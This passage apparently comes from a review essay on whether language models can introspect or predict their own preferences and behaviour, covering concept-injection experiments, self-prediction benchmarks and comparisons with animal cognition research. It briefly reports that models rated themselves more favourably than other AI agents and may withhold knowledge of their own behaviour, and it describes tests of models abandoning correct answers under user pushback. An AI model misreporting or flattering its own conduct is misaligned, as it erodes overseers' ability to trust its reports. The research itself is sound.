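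Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to level four, because the model had to distinguish its own intentions from something imposed on it. He asked it for the first word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, it usually said it was an accident. If he injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often claimed to have meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the pattern after the forced answer did not have this effect.

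So the model's claim to have meant the word depended partly on its activity before the word appeared. The experiment also shows that such a claim can easily be wrong, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention. It tested claims about what the model intended to say, in this case "bread", rather than what it wanted.

Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections specifically. In Lindsey's main experiment, the model's internal activity was unusual on every trial with an injection. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without an injection. Four openly available models often reported these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. The models seem to have been detecting anything odd, rather than injections in particular. Singh and colleagues could not run this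 test on the Claude models, but Lindsey suggests that a mechanism for detecting anomalies could explain his results.

Lindsey uses "introspection" only for access to one's current internal states, and "self-modelling" for knowledge of how one would behave in some situation, which is what Binder and colleagues tested. He thinks their models did use a kind of privileged access, because a model can draw on the concepts it has itself learned, but he does not think the results show that the models were explicitly aware of their own processing.

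On this distinction, a preference self-model falls under self-modelling. The shopper who buys lamb for tomorrow is predicting a hunger she does not yet feel, so even perfect access to her present state would not be enough. A model might therefore notice every injected thought but predict its own choices badly, or the reverse. Level four depends on whether models assign their internal states to the assistant they are playing or keep them apart from those of the user. Lindsey leaves this open, along with whether models could detect an injected preference.

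### Knowledge of oneself or of AI models in general

Even an accurate description of oneself may apply equally well to everyone else. A man who predicts that he will eat too much at a wedding is probably right, but he may only know what people do at weddings. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) checked for this across nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve versions of language models from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extra reasoning.

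One set of tests measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user pushes back. The rate varies by subject, so a model with accurate self-knowledge should be able to predict in which subjects it gives in most. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict its rates, then asked the same questions without referring to the model. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and the model's measured behaviour.

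| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
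| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When they were shown the exact questions, their answers about themselves correlated with their own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. An outside model was also better at predicting a model's behaviour from its past results than the model itself was (0.28 against 0.19).

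These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be no individual differences to predict. The models did behave nearly alike on some tests, such as one of factual knowledge, where only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation was specific to individual models. But self-prediction was also weak on tests of whether models follow a company's policies while carrying out tasks, where the figure was about 97 per cent.

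Models did describe themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully determine whether wrong predictions came from ignorance or misreporting, so some models may have information about their behaviour that they do not report. The larger models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller ones', but the uncertainty was wide enough to hide a modest improvement.

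The positive results from Binder and colleagues are compatible with this, because they asked about one answer to one question, which a model can compute when asked. A model does not compute a rate across hundreds of situations while producing any single answer, so Blandfort and Pawar suggest that it may have nothing to read the rate from. They also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions, but the training changed how they behaved, so they partly described their behaviour before the training.

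Plunkett and colleagues' models could report a pattern across many choices, but those choices all followed the same five weights. Whether a model gives in to a user probably depends on many influences, and nobody has trained a model to keep them constant.

Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung, in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), compared models' stated preferences with the topics they chose in a virtual environment, and found that the two tended to agree. This agreement is some evidence that the models have preferences, but weaker evidence that they know them. A model may have learned from text that AI assistants enjoy philosophy, and then both say that it enjoys philosophy and choose to discuss it. Blandfort and Pawar object that earlier comparisons of statements with behaviour lacked a control for such shared knowledge. Researchers could control for it by checking whether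 a model's statements predict its own choices of topic better than another model's statements do.

### How the controls compare with those for animals

Most of the alternative explanations for what language models say have a counterpart in research on animals, and so do the controls.

| Simpler explanation | Control with animals | Control with language models |
|---|---|---|
| The subject learned the answer beforehand | Offer an ape a mixture it has never tasted | Instil random preferences through choices alone |
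| It reads the answer from its own behaviour | Exclude cues such as hesitation | Ask in a separate conversation, or before the model mentions the concept |
| It responds to something in its surroundings | Keep the chamber the same | Test a classifier that sees only the prompt |
| It follows a rule that fits others of its kind | Compare each animal with its own record | Ask about AI agents in general, or ask another model |

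The first row shows how far the comparison goes. An ape can't remember a mixture it has never tasted, but it can still average what it remembers about the ingredients. A model with random preferences can't borrow its answers, but it can still retrieve weights that it stored as it learned to choose. In both cases, the subject may be using a record of past experience that wasn't designed for self-prediction.

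Language models have one large advantage as subjects. Researchers can look inside them, switch off parts and see whether their reports and choices change together, which nobody can yet do with a jay's memory of its peanuts. Their disadvantage is that they are trained on text about so many minds, including accounts of experiments like these.

The tests on language models also lack the interesting feature of the jay experiments, a preference that changes with the subject's own state. Macbeth's weights stayed the same throughout, so the models never had to predict a preference that differed from the present one. Researchers could test this by using conversation length in place of hunger. They could train a model, only through its choices, to favour puzzles early in a long conversation and stories late in it. At the start of a new conversation, they would ask it to pick the task it will do at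 the end, having never trained it to choose in advance. The model would pick a puzzle if it went by its present preference and a story if it predicted its later one.

The researchers would have to let the conversation finish and then offer the choice again, to check that the model did prefer the story by then. They would also have to give a second model the record of the first model's choices and ask it to predict what the first would choose at the end. If the second model predicted this just as well, the first would have shown that it can forecast its preference, but not that it has private information about it.
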